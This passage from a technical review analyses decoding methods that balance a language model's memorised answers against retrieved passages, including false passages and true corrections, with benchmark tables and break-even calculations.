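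- In the **helpful** slice, the model is wrong without the passage, and the passage contains the answer.

The controlled test uses 300 questions from each slice. For the restated and distractor slices, Tao and Agrawal kept only questions that the model answered correctly with a margin of at least 0.8 over the first eight tokens. For the helpful slice, they kept only questions that ordinary decoding answered correctly with the passage. This selection makes it clear what a good decoder should do on each question, but it also favours the method. Memory passes the margin test in step 1 almost automatically, and the test leaves out the hard cases, in which the model knows the answer but is not very sure of it.

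The divergence threshold controls how often the decoder falls back to memory. These are the scores for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with the step 1 test alone:

| Divergence threshold | Restated | Distractor | Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.59 | 78.57 | 90.15 |
| 0.2 | 95.86 | 83.60 | 87.12 |
| 0.3 | 96.82 | 87.57 | 83.33 |
| 0.5 | 99.04 | 94.44 | 45.45 |

A higher threshold saves more answers from distractors but loses more corrections, so switching still has the same trade-off as a fixed weight. Tao and Agrawal chose 0.3 because it gave the best overall score. They had no separate questions for tuning, so the scores on these slices are somewhat inflated. They used the same three thresholds for Llama 3.1 70B and Ministral 3 8B without retuning.

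With all three steps, the 8-billion-parameter model scores 97.4% on restated passages and 97.1% on helpful ones. For distractors, one table in the paper gives 89.4% and another gives 79.4% with the same settings. The lower figure is more plausible, since the paper notes that the later steps can lower accuracy on distractors, and 89.4% would be higher than the 87.6% from step 1 alone.

The contrastive rule hardly matters. It chose only 1% to 2% of the tokens across six sets of questions. Tao and Agrawal also tried using the passage prediction directly whenever step 1 failed, and on 100 questions from each of four sets, the scores stayed within one point of the full method. The evidence is not entirely consistent, because a separate sweep gave much worse scores with a step 2 threshold of 0, which should also rule out contrast. Overall, these results suggest that most of the benefit comes from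 picking one of the two sources, and someone building such a decoder could start without the third step.

The share of tokens copied from memory can overstate how much the answers depend on memory. On HotpotQA with distracting paragraphs, NWCAD took 61% of its tokens from memory, although the 8-billion-parameter model answered only 14.8% of those questions correctly without the passages. Many of these tokens probably finish a name that the passage prediction began, or end the answer. The predictions with and without the passages usually agree at such points, so it makes no difference which one the decoder copies.

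Averaged over ten question sets, the method raised the same model's exact match score from 45.9 with ordinary decoding to 59.4. When GPT-4o-mini judged whether the answers were right in meaning, the average rose only from 73.4 to 74.6. Most of the exact-match gain therefore seems to come from the wording and length of the answers. Copying the memory prediction could have this effect, because a model without a passage has less text to quote and tends to stop sooner.

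### Passages that escape the fallback

Step 1 protects memory only when the passage changes the prediction slightly. Otherwise, step 2 follows the passage if the passage prediction has even a small margin. The rule treats a small change as a sign that the passage contains nothing useful and a large change as a sign that it contains evidence, but a false passage can also cause a large change. In the more forceful version of the two-date example, the passage prediction gives "1978" 0.94 and "1979" 0.04. The divergence rises to 0.60, and NWCAD answers 1978.

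*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding a passage made six models abandon learned answers in over 60% of cases, whether or not the passage was relevant. It also cites a test in which models given fluent passages written to contradict their memory followed the passages 96% of the time.

Tao and Agrawal's results show that misleading passages can still lower accuracy substantially despite the fallback to memory. On a subset of 100 distractor questions not filtered for confidence, Llama 3.1 8B scored 50% without the passage, 29% with it and 31% with NWCAD. The method recovered only two of the 21 points lost with the passage. Yet across the whole distractor slice, it copied 74% of its tokens from memory, so the other 26% must often include the token that decides the answer.

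The paper's main results are much better, with the same model scoring 60.4% without the passage, 36.2% with it and 66.0% with NWCAD. The two larger tests are hard to reconcile. A sweep over the full pool of 763 distractor questions gives only 30.0% at the default thresholds, or about 229 correct answers, while the controlled test implies at least 238 correct answers on just 300 questions from the same pool. Until another group repeats the experiment, the protection against near-miss passages is uncertain, and the name "No-Worse" is accurate only for answers on which the decoder falls back to memory at every token.

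### Adaptive Regime Routing

ARR separates the choice of direction from the size of the adjustment. It compares the highest probability in each prediction to choose the direction, and uses the divergence for the size:

if the passage prediction has the higher top probability: w = 1 + JSD

otherwise: w = 1 − JSD

With base-2 logarithms, this gives a weight between 0 and 2. When the two predictions are the same, the weight is 1 and the rule reduces to ordinary decoding. When they differ, ARR moves towards the more confident prediction, and moves further the more they differ. ARR has no thresholds to tune.

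Unlike AdaCAD, which uses the same divergence, ARR can bring the weight below 1. But its weight jumps abruptly where the two top probabilities cross. In the example with two dates, memory's top probability is 0.70 and the passage prediction's is 0.65, so the weight is about 0.75. If the passage prediction gave "1978" slightly more than 0.70, the weight would jump to about 1.3.

Jiang and colleagues tested ARR on their resistance cases. The scores are exact match for base models:

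| Model | Without the passage | Ordinary decoding | Fixed weight of 0.75 | ARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 91.50 | 4.50 | 17.75 | 33.25 |
| Mistral 7B | 71.75 | 5.25 | 15.75 | 22.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.25 | 1.00 | 3.50 | 15.75 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.25 | 1.75 | 11.25 | 17.00 |

On these cases, ARR scored far above ordinary decoding, while CAD, COIECD, AdaCAD and CoCoA never scored above it. With all four models, ARR also did better than a fixed weight of 0.75 on both resistance and correction cases, so its gain isn't just a different trade-off between the two. However, it scored a few points below ordinary decoding on correction cases with three of the models. Most false passages still mislead the models, and ARR recovered between a sixth and a third of the accuracy lost to them, depending on the model.

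The pattern was similar for instruction-tuned models. On resistance cases, ARR raised the exact-match score from 0.75 to 24.50 for Llama 3 8B, from 2.50 to 26.50 for Mistral 7B and from 0.50 to 11.00 for Llama 2 13B. Qwen2.5-7B answered in full sentences, which made exact match useless, but its word-overlap score rose from 7.7 to 10.8.

### How much the direction and the size matter

ARR takes its direction from the top probabilities, one of the two confidence signals that Jiang and colleagues found better than divergence at telling correction cases from resistance cases. They then kept this signal and varied the size of the adjustment. For Qwen2.5-7B, these are average exact-match scores over correction, resistance and agreement cases, and over four ordinary question sets:

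| Rule | Three conflict cases | Ordinary question sets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 58.8 | 41.5 |
| AdaCAD | 54.8 | 38.2 |
| ARR, constant size of 0.5 | 59.9 | 37.8 |
| ARR, size from KL divergence | 62.1 | 35.8 |
| ARR, size from Jensen–Shannon divergence | 63.3 | 40.1 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the direction of the adjustment matters more than its size, since even the constant version beats AdaCAD by five points on the conflict cases. But ordinary decoding also beats AdaCAD there, and the constant version improves on ordinary decoding by only 1.1 points. Replacing the constant with the Jensen–Shannon divergence adds another 3.4. For this model, size seems to matter at least as much as direction, presumably because a constant adjustment also disturbs tokens on which the two runs already agree.

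### Why the right direction may not be enough

ARR can fail on a false passage in two ways. If the prediction with the passage is more confident than the prediction from memory, the rule amplifies the false answer. If the prediction from memory is more confident, the rule moves towards memory but may stop before the reversal point.

The two-date example fails in the second way. Memory is more confident, so ARR correctly reduces the passage's influence, but its weight of about 0.75 is still above the reversal point of 0.67, and the decoder outputs 1978. To recover the true answer, the weight 1 − JSD has to fall below m / (m + p), which means:

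JSD > p / (m + p)

With m at 1.95 and p at 0.96, the divergence would have to be above 0.33.

A two-token example shows when ARR is likely to reach that point. Suppose each run assigns about 80% to a different token, with memory's probability slightly higher. The reversal point is then a weight of about 0.5. The divergence is 0.28, which gives a weight of 0.72, so ARR selects the passage's token. If each run assigns about 95% instead, the divergence is 0.71 and the weight falls to 0.29, so ARR selects memory's token. ARR therefore restores memory's answer when both runs assign very high probabilities to their top tokens, and keeps the passage's answer when both probabilities are more moderate.

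NWCAD does the opposite in these two cases. It keeps memory's token at 80%, where the divergence is below 0.3, and follows the passage at 95%. A large divergence makes NWCAD switch from memory to the passage, but it moves ARR closer to memory once memory is the more confident side. Three versions of the two-date example show the difference. In each pair, the first probability is for "1979" and the second is for "1978", and a third token has the rest.

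| Memory prediction | Passage prediction | Divergence | NWCAD | ARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.10 | 0.25, 0.65 | 0.26 | 1979 | 1978 (w = 0.75) |
| 0.95, 0.03 | 0.15, 0.80 | 0.56 | 1978 | 1979 (w = 0.44) |
| 0.70, 0.10 | 0.04, 0.94 | 0.60 | 1978 | 1978 (w = 1.60) |

The last row is the most worrying for a system that must handle false passages. The passage affects the model too strongly to trigger NWCAD's fallback, and because it also makes the model more confident than memory does, ARR raises the probability of the false year from 0.94 to above 0.99. A well-written passage that states its answer plainly will often have these effects whether the answer is right or wrong, and if it is right, both rules would be correct to follow the passage.

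### One decision for the whole answer

Switching back to memory comes too late once the answer has begun with a false name, as with Whoopi Goldberg. A system can instead finish one answer with the passage and one without it, then choose between them. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) describes several rules for choosing. A system can keep the memory answer if its confidence is above a threshold, accept the passage answer if confidence in the passage is above a threshold, or choose the answer with the higher average token probability.

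Averaging token probabilities can overstate the model's confidence in names and dates, because the later tokens of a name are easy to predict once it has begun. Suppose the memory answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.98, and the passage answer has one token at 0.70. The memory answer wins with an average of 0.74, although its first token, which distinguishes it from the passage answer, had a probability of only 0.50.

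In *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) also make one routing decision per question, but base it on the network's attention weights, which indicate how much each new token draws on the earlier text. They train a small classifier to predict from these weights whether the passage conflicts with memory. If it predicts no conflict, the model uses ordinary greedy decoding with the passage. If it predicts a conflict, the decoder applies a contrastive rule like CAD, with a strength that varies from token to token. At the published settings, the passage weight in that branch is between 1.5 and 2.

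The method therefore gives the passage priority over memory in both branches. It is designed to avoid the damage CAD does when the two don't conflict. On NQ-Swap, with the altered answer counted as correct, it raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 47.2% to 65.3%. On ordinary Natural Questions, it raised accuracy from 67.4% to 73.4%, while CAD lowered it to 51.0%. GPT-4o judged the answers, so these figures are not comparable with exact-match scores.

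The classifier works fairly well. On a set of questions that Zhou and colleagues built from altered Wikidata entries, it was right 84.7% of the time with Llama 2 7B, and replacing its predictions with random ones lowered answer accuracy from 81.1% to 71.5%. It needs training examples, and accuracy on NQ-Swap fell from 54.2% to 49.9% when those examples came from the Wikidata set instead. To resist false passages, a designer could have the model answer from memory whenever the classifier detects a conflict, but this would also reject correct passages that contradict the model's memory.

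## When the passage is correct but the model finds it unlikely

Rules that protect a model's memory from false passages also protect it from the true corrections that retrieval is meant to supply.

A correct passage is *unusual* here if its answer has a low probability in the memory prediction. The term describes what the model has learned, so the fact itself may be ordinary. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) gives the example of PayPal, where Enrique Lores became chief executive on 1 March 2026. A passage that names Lores is unusual for a model that learned only about his predecessor, Alex Chriss.

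### Little-known facts and confident errors

Without the passage, the model can give a correct answer a low probability for two reasons. The fact may be little known, such as the birthplace of a minor footballer, so the model spreads its probability over many candidates. The model may also be confidently wrong and put most of the probability on one incorrect answer. Such errors arise when an office changes hands, a medical body revises its advice, a historian corrects a record, or the subject of the question shares a name with somebody more famous.

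The reversal point (the passage weight w at which the preferred token changes) is much higher for a confident error. Suppose that in both cases the right answer has a probability of 0.02 from memory and 0.80 with the passage in the prompt, where its main rival has 0.10.

| | Rival's probability from memory | Reversal point |
|---|---|---|
| Little-known fact | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Confident error | 0.90 | 0.65 |

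An even blend (w = 0.5) produces the corrected answer in the first case but not in the second, even though the right answer was equally unlikely in both.

Rules that set the passage's weight according to the model's confidence widen the gap between confident errors and little-known facts. Suppose a third token takes the rest of the probability in the passage prediction, and also in the memory prediction for the confident error. ACD's entropy rule then gives the passage a weight of 0.37 for the confident error, well below the reversal point. For the little-known fact, the weight is at least 0.83, provided no candidate has a probability above 0.04 in the memory prediction. Reducing the passage's weight in this way therefore does little harm where the model knows little, but it does harm where the model's answer is out of date or was learned wrongly and firmly.

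A model can give an outdated answer without seeming uncertain. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a benchmark for finding when a model's training data ends, describes a model that based its health advice on outdated, less protective thresholds and gave no sign of doubt.

*Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* compared how often models correct confident and uncertain errors under ordinary decoding. The researchers asked seven models several times whether a claim was true, without evidence, and called a verdict confident if every run agreed. They then supplied accurate evidence for the claims that the models had got wrong. Each model corrected a smaller share of its confident errors (25% to 44% across models) than of its uncertain ones (27% to 67%).

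The pattern was less regular for claims about events that took place after the models' training ended. Two of the seven models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-32B, corrected confident errors slightly more often than uncertain ones. All 3,995 of these claims were true, and the models had wrongly rejected them when given no evidence. Given an accurate source, Phi-4 still rejected 75% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash 74%, while Llama 3 8B rejected only 3%. But Llama 3 8B was also the easiest to mislead, changing about 70% of its correct verdicts when given false evidence. It seems to accept true news because it accepts whatever the prompt contains.

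### The same predictions with a different truth

In the running example, the memory prediction gives "1979" a probability of 0.70, "1978" 0.10 and a third token 0.20. The passage prediction gives them 0.25, 0.65 and 0.10. So far 1979 has been the true year. Now take a second question that produces exactly the same six numbers, but on which the model learned a date that historians later corrected. The passage contains the correction, and 1978 is true. The argument against any rule that uses only the two predictions runs as follows:

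1. The rule computes its output from the memory prediction and the passage prediction, and has no other input.
2. Both questions give it the same two predictions.
3. It therefore gives the same answer to both.
4. The two questions have different right answers.
5. The rule gets at least one of them wrong.

ACD, NWCAD and the confidence rule of Zhao and colleagues all answered 1979, so they get the first question right and the second wrong. Ordinary decoding, CAD, AdaCAD and ARR all answered 1978, with the opposite result. Choosing at random doesn't help either. A rule that answers 1979 with probability *r* is right with probability *r* on the first question and at most 1 − *r* on the second, so the two probabilities add up to at most 1.

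The argument also applies to better thresholds and more elaborate formulas, because its first premise covers every function of the two predictions. Entropy, margins and divergence are all computed from those predictions, so adding them may describe the disagreement in more detail but adds no information about the year in question.

Only the second premise is open to challenge. Real predictions assign probabilities to tens of thousands of tokens, so two questions will almost never produce identical predictions. If predictions with a true passage tend to differ from predictions with a false one, a rule could use the difference to do better than chance. Confidence is the obvious candidate, and entropy comparisons in earlier tests did separate the cases to some extent. The argument therefore proves only that a rule can distinguish true passages from false ones to the extent that the predictions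 differ systematically between them. Where they don't, the rule relies on an assumption about how often passages are correct.

### Why confidence needs a base rate

Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, put the bet into the form of Bayes' rule. For conflicts in which exactly one source is right:

odds that the passage is right = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds compare how often the passage is right with how often the model's memory is right in conflicts of this kind. A confidence signal can supply only the likelihood ratio, which compares how often predictions like these occur when the passage is right with how often they occur when memory is right.

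Suppose the confidence values in the running example are half as common when the passage is right as when memory is right. If each source is right in half of all conflicts, the odds that the passage is right are 1 × ½, so memory is right two times in three and the decoder should keep 1979. In a deployment where passages are right in 80% of conflicts, the odds are 4 × ½, so the passage is right two times in three and the decoder should choose 1978, even though the confidence values are the same.

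Good calibration is not enough to decide between a model's memory and a conflicting passage, because conflicts are not a random sample of questions. A well-calibrated model is right on 90% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.90. Suppose it answers 1,000 questions with that confidence, 900 of them correctly. If every passage is true, the passages conflict with memory only on the 100 questions that the model got wrong, so memory is wrong in every conflict. If 10% of the passages are false, regardless of whether the model's memory is correct, memory is right in 90 conflicts and the passage in another 90. In these conflicts, an answer with a confidence of 0.90 is no more likely to be right than the passage.

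More generally, if memory is right with probability c, and a share t of passages is true independently of that, memory deserves to win a conflict only when:

c × (1−t) > (1−c) × t, which simplifies to c > t

If the model is 70% confident in 1979 from memory, keeping that answer is justified only if fewer than 70% of comparable passages are true. To make this comparison, the decoder would need calibrated confidence and a separate estimate of the retriever's reliability. The published rules for weighting the predictions made with and without the passage do not include that estimate.

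Models may not be well calibrated on facts that change over time. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) excludes such claims and warns that calibration may transfer poorly to specialised subjects. The paper studies stated confidence and signals from repeated sampling and doesn't measure token probabilities directly, but retrieval matters most for the kind of claims it excludes.

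A low probability is also poor evidence that a statement is false. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) compared improbable sentences with impossible ones. Under some conditions, every model tested did worse than chance at giving the possible sentence the higher probability. The models rated a brake issuing a parking ticket as more likely than an explorer doing so, presumably because brakes have more to do with cars. A prediction from memory measures how well a statement fits familiar text, so a surprising but true statement can get a lower probability than an impossible one that matches the topic.

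Pham and Tran tested how well the Jensen–Shannon divergence indicates whether the prompt or the model is right. They used GRACE, a benchmark they built from Wikidata, which keeps each question fixed and changes only the facts in the prompt. With false facts, AdaCAD's divergence for Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.375 on questions the model could answer unaided and 0.367 on questions it could not, with no detectable difference between the two. The divergence was 0.069 higher with false facts than with true ones. Because AdaCAD follows the prompt more when the divergence is higher, this difference leads it to follow false facts slightly more than true ones.

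Whether AdaCAD helps depends on whether the facts are true. Pham and Tran's score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with abstentions counting as zero. With true facts, AdaCAD scored 66.8 and ordinary decoding 55.7. With false facts, on questions the model could answer unaided, AdaCAD gave wrong answers 69.7% of the time and ordinary decoding 19.9%, mainly because ordinary decoding abstained more. AdaCAD's gain with true facts is larger than its results in Jiang and colleagues' tests would suggest. GRACE extracts a short answer from a long output before scoring it, so wordiness lowers scores less there.

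Comparing confidence directly works somewhat better but has a drawback. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) had GPT-4o answer with and without a document and kept the answer with the higher average token probability. Answers given with a document tended to have very high probabilities whether or not they were right, so a second version ranked each answer's probability among answers given under the same condition, with or without a document, and compared the ranks.

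| Model and rule | Accuracy | Misled by a false document | Failed to take a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ordinary | 61.5 | 30.4 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o, higher probability | 69.3 | 19.4 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o, higher rank | 75.4 | 10.7 | 8.5 |
| Llama 3, ordinary | 50.0 | 26.4 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3, higher rank | 64.9 | 11.1 | 18.8 |

Confidence clearly helps the model choose when to return to memory, since returning at random the same number of times would have left GPT-4o at 57.5. But GPT-4o failed to accept a correction four times as often as before, and Llama 3 nine times as often. Overall accuracy rose because the dataset, with up to ten altered versions of each original, contains far more false documents than an ordinary search would return. Wu and colleagues warn against reading its error rates as those of real systems.

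### What restraint cost in the tests

The trade-off that Jiang and colleagues found when they varied w for Llama 3 8B also appeared in their other models. From w = 0 to w = 0.75, accuracy changed as follows:

| Model | Correction cases (passage right) | Resistance cases (memory right) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2% to 71% | 92% to 18% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% to 66% | 72% to 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% to 73% | 74% to 4% |
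| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0% to 92% | 82% to 5% |

No model has a fixed weight that is good at both, because raising w carries correction and resistance cases past their reversal points together.

Reducing w slightly from ordinary decoding (w = 1) can lose more points on correction cases than it gains on resistance cases. When w dropped from 1 to 0.75, Mistral 7B gained 10.5 points on resistance cases and lost about 25 on correction cases, while Qwen2.5-7B gained 2.5 and lost about 16. Only the base version of Llama 3 8B gained on both. It also improved when the passage and the model's memory were both right, which suggests that part of its gain came from shorter, tidier answers.

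ARR, which sets the direction by comparing the two top probabilities, has a much better trade-off. The scores below are exact match, with ordinary decoding first and ARR second. For Natural Questions, the prompt contained the dataset's supporting passage.

| Model | Correction cases | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 59.50 → 75.00 | 31.61 → 36.37 |
| Mistral 7B | 91.25 → 88.00 | 39.25 → 36.90 |
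| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.50 → 85.75 | 60.35 → 48.38 |
| Llama 2 13B | 86.50 → 84.25 | 46.54 → 43.43 |

Jiang and colleagues say ARR improves results on resistance cases without sacrificing correction, but this holds only for Llama 3 8B. The other three models lost two to four points on correction. The 12-point loss on Natural Questions with Qwen2.5-7B is more worrying, because the passages were good and ordinary decoding already used them well. A change in wording cannot explain all of that loss, since the word-overlap score also fell, from 70.9 to 61.2. On TriviaQA, where Qwen's memory is more useful, ARR raised exact match from 39.15 to 44.90.

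The small losses on correction cases may also understate the danger from confident errors. A fact counted as a correction case if the model answered all three wordings of the question wrongly, even if its wrong answers differed. The test therefore mixes firm errors with guesses, and a rule that follows confidence should handle the guesses well. Jiang and colleagues report only the combined figure, so their results don't show how much of the loss comes from firm errors. Wrong memories made up 11% to 20% of the facts they tried, depending on the model.

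### Real corrections under ordinary decoding

Decoding studies rarely use passages that are both true and new to the model, but research on knowledge conflicts does, mostly with ordinary decoding. Those results give a rough idea of how much accuracy a model could lose if decoding reduced the influence of such passages.

In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) collected questions that a model answered wrongly from memory, then supplied a real document with the right answer. In one example, a model answered that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, and the document said cholera. Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral kept their wrong answers in 0.1% to 6.2% of cases, depending on the model and the dataset. For Llama 2 7B and Mixtral, about 77% of the answers became correct and about 21% changed to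 a different wrong answer. Those models are old, but if ordinary decoding already accepts most true corrections, lowering the passage weight can add few more and could lose many.

The remaining failures were more likely when the model's initial wrong answer also appeared in the document. This happens very often in reports of a change. For example, an article about a new chief executive will usually name the old one.

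Walters and colleagues tested newer models on 225 facts that had changed after training, drawn from sources such as company filings, drug labels and football transfers. Without search, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answered 24 of 103 open questions correctly. With a fixed set of search results, Luna and six open-weight configurations answered 86% to 95% correctly, not counting abstentions. Much of the remaining error came from models reading only the short extracts in the search results. For example, when Luna searched for the head of PayPal, it opened no pages and wrongly answered that Chriss still held the post.

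Putting the page directly into the prompt greatly reduced errors. On about 50 claims about sport, gemma-4-31b accepted the outdated claim 14 times when it had to find the page and never when the page was in the prompt. Qwen3-8B improved less, from 16 errors to 8.

To study the failures that remained, Walters and colleagues traced the scores of a player's old and new clubs through the layers of three networks. In the failed cases with Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, the new club scored higher at first in the upper layers, but the old club overtook it before the output. The page had raised the new club's score but had not lowered the old club's score enough. Amplification might recover some of these answers, whereas restraint could only make them worse. However, Walters and colleagues did not test a decoding rule, and their prompts also stated the old club as a fact, so both the text and the model's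 memory supported the old answer.

A model can also recognise a correction without fully adopting it. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave 14 models an old medical recommendation together with evidence from its updated version, for 1,709 real guideline revisions. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, reflected the change in 98.0% of its answers but included the whole of it in only 77.9%. The figures for Qwen3-4B were 90.8% and 58.5%. The gap was widest where one recommendation replaced another. Qwen3-4B recognised 94.5% of these changes but fully adopted 41.1%.

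Most of these incomplete answers did not result from keeping old advice. Qwen3-4B kept outdated content in 5.9% of all its answers, and omissions, such as a missing condition on who should receive a treatment, were common. Outdated content remained in 10.7% of answers when the revision changed the strength or certainty of a recommendation, compared with 3.0% when it added a new one. Another 4.5% of all answers mixed old and new advice. A decoder that sets a new weight for each token could produce more of these mixtures, for example by taking the new drug from the passage but the dose from the model's memory.

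*ClashEval* altered the values in documents by known amounts and found that models adopted a value less often the further it lay from their own answer. Without the document, GPT-4o gave the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation as 20 mg. It accepted the correct figure of 30 mg from the original document and 45 mg from an altered version, but went back to 20 mg when the document said 300 mg. Models also adopted a document's value less often when they had been more confident in their own answer without it. For every 10-point rise in the probability of that answer, adoption fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject.

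This behaviour filters out absurd values but lets plausible errors through. It would also filter out a true figure that differed greatly from the old one. However, *Task Matters* (2025) found that the supposed preference for plausible text did not strictly hold when a text openly contradicted a model's memory. In a later test on tasks that required the model to use the text, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with implausible contradictions than with no contradiction, so surprising text still causes difficulty for models much stronger than those in *ClashEval*.

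### What NQ-Swap can stand in for

Many papers use NQ-Swap to test whether a decoder accepts corrections, as Kim and colleagues did for ACD. The indistinguishability argument gives this use some support, because a rule that follows a false passage will also follow a true one that produces the same predictions.

The inference depends on how closely the passages resemble real corrections, and they differ in several ways. Their answers are false and chosen at random. Kortukov and colleagues quote an example in which the fashion designer Mary Quant guards the gates of heaven in place of Saint Peter. A real successor or a revised dose is usually more plausible. The automatic replacement also removes every mention of the original answer, whereas a real report of a change often includes the old value. Kortukov and colleagues found that models were most likely to fail when the passage included the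 original answer.

NQ-Swap also differs from real corrections in what the model remembers. The original answer in NQ-Swap is normally true, so a model that knows it has learned something correct and often well known. When a passage makes a real correction, the model's memory is wrong, either because the fact has changed or because the model never learned it properly. The dataset therefore can't be used to measure how often reducing a passage's influence makes the model reject such corrections.

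A high score on NQ-Swap is therefore evidence of faithfulness to the passage. In *FIDES*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) present a decoder that amplifies the passage's influence most at tokens where several internal signals indicate a conflict. It followed the altered passages more often than every other method they compared, in all 18 combinations of model and dataset. They describe it as a rule for following evidence, and state that it can follow wrong evidence when retrieval fails or someone has tampered with the text.

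### When restraint helps overall

Whether a given rule is worth using depends on how often each kind of conflict occurs. Let f be the share of conflicts in which the passage is right. Let g be the accuracy that restraint gains when memory is right, and h the accuracy it loses when the passage is right. On conflicts, restraint beats ordinary decoding if:

(1−f) × g > f × h, or equivalently f < g / (g + h)

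This follows from a result that Pham and Tran prove for any rule that ignores f. If only the proportions of the cases change, the rule's average score follows a straight line between its score when all passages are right and its score when all are wrong. The lines for two rules cross at most once, and the formula gives the crossing point. The result also covers adaptive rules such as ARR, which changes its weight from token to token but would treat a newspaper's archive and a spammed forum the same way.

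The measurements of Jiang and colleagues give these break-even points, with ordinary decoding as the comparison:

| Model and rule | Gain when memory is right (g) | Loss when passage is right (h) | Helps if the passage is right in fewer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, w = 0.75 | 2.5 | 16.5 | 13% of conflicts |
| Mistral 7B, w = 0.75 | 10.5 | 25.3 | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARR | 14.8 | 3.8 | 80% |
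| Mistral 7B, ARR | 17.3 | 3.3 | 84% |
| Llama 2 13B, ARR | 15.3 | 2.3 | 87% |

In *Astute RAG*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024) provide an estimate of f from real search. They ran about 1,000 questions from four datasets through Google Search and gave the top ten results to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model's memory conflicted with the results on 19.2% of the questions. Memory was right in 47.4% of these conflicts and the search results in 52.6%.

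In 1,000 such questions there would be 192 conflicts, with memory right in 91 and the passages right in 101. If the figures for Mistral 7B applied, ARR would save about 16 answers and lose 3, for a net gain of 12 after rounding. With the same retriever, a fixed weight of 0.75 would save 10 and lose 26, a net loss. This calculation illustrates the method but is not a forecast, because the conflict rate and the gains come from different models.

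The result can reverse when the same system is used differently. Suppose it answers questions about recent appointments from a reliable news feed, and the passage is right in 95% of conflicts. Among the same number of conflicts, ARR would save about 2 answers and lose 6. ARR would save more answers than it loses in a system that searches pages anyone can edit on subjects the model knows well, where false passages may cause most of the conflicts.

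The effect on questions without a conflict can outweigh the effect on questions with one, because there are many more of them. In the example with 1,000 questions, a loss of 1.5 points on the 808 without a conflict would cancel ARR's net gain of 12 answers. With ARR, Mistral 7B lost 2.35 points on Natural Questions and gained 1.2 on TriviaQA, so whether ARR helps overall depends on the kind of question. Qwen2.5-7B's loss on Natural Questions amounts to 120 answers in 1,000, while at Wang and colleagues' conflict rate ARR would prevent only 13 wrong answers caused by false passages.

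The errors may also not be equally harmful. If missing a true correction does five times as much harm as accepting a false passage, h is multiplied by five in the formula. ARR's break-even point for Mistral 7B then falls from 84% to 51%, just below the share of conflicts in which search results were correct in the test with Google. A medical service that must keep up with revised doses could reasonably reject a decoder that a trivia service should adopt, even if both had the same model and retriever.

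## Adding information that the two predictions lack

Every rule so far uses only the memory prediction and the passage prediction, so it cannot distinguish a false passage from a true correction when both lead to the same probabilities. To tell them apart, a decoder needs other information. Researchers have tried using the user's instructions, the words of the passage, the other passages in the search results, and records of where each passage came from.

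### The user's purpose

When a passage is false, a user who wants to know what the document says needs a different answer from a user who wants the truth. Intent-Guided Decoding turns that difference into a number. Jin and colleagues run the model on three kinds of prompt:

- The **user prompt** is the ordinary one, with the question, the retrieved passages and the user's instruction.
- The **passage prompt** tells the model to follow the text strictly and includes only a short extract, chosen because it shares rare words with the question.
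- The **memory prompt** asks the question without any passage, in three wordings whose predictions the decoder averages.

At each token, the decoder multiplies the ordinary prediction by the ratio of the other two, raised to a power λ:

final(y) ∝ user(y) × [passage(y) / memory(y)]^λ

A positive λ strengthens the passage and a negative λ weakens it. If the user prompt and the passage prompt gave the same prediction, this would be the combining formula with w = 1 + λ, so a λ of −0.5 would blend memory and passage evenly. The decoder sets λ in three steps:

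1. It measures the conflict, as the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the passage and memory predictions over their most probable tokens. Below 0.10 there is no correction. Between 0.10 and 0.35 the correction grows, slowly at first, and above 0.35 it applies in full.
2. It chooses a direction. The probability that the passage should prevail starts at 0.9 if the user asked the model to follow the passage and at 0.3 if the user asked for the truth. The decoder then shifts this probability towards whichever prediction has the lower entropy. A result above 0.5 makes λ positive, and a result below 0.5 makes it negative.
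3. It reduces λ if the favoured source looks unreliable, either because the extract does not support the passage's answer or because the three closed-book wordings give different answers.

With π for the probability from the second step, the whole calculation is:

λ = maximum strength × conflict × (2π − 1) × reliability

In the running example, the memory prediction gives "1979" a probability of 0.70 and the passage prediction gives "1978" 0.65. Their entropies are almost equal, so the direction of the correction depends on the user's purpose. The factor 2π − 1 is −0.41 for a user who wants the truth and 0.79 for one who wants the passage's answer. This rule can therefore correct the same two predictions in opposite directions, which none of the earlier rules could do. But the correction is weak, because a divergence of 0.255 activates only 38% of it. Even if all three closed-book wordings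 agreed, the maximum strength would have to be above 2 for the answer to change to 1979.

A filter can also return the answer from memory before any of this happens. It does so only if the closed-book wordings mostly agree, their answer differs from the passage's, the memory prompt favours its own answer by at least three to one per token, and the user prompt does not favour the passage's answer. The running example fails the last condition because the ordinary prediction favours 1978.

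### What the purpose added in the tests

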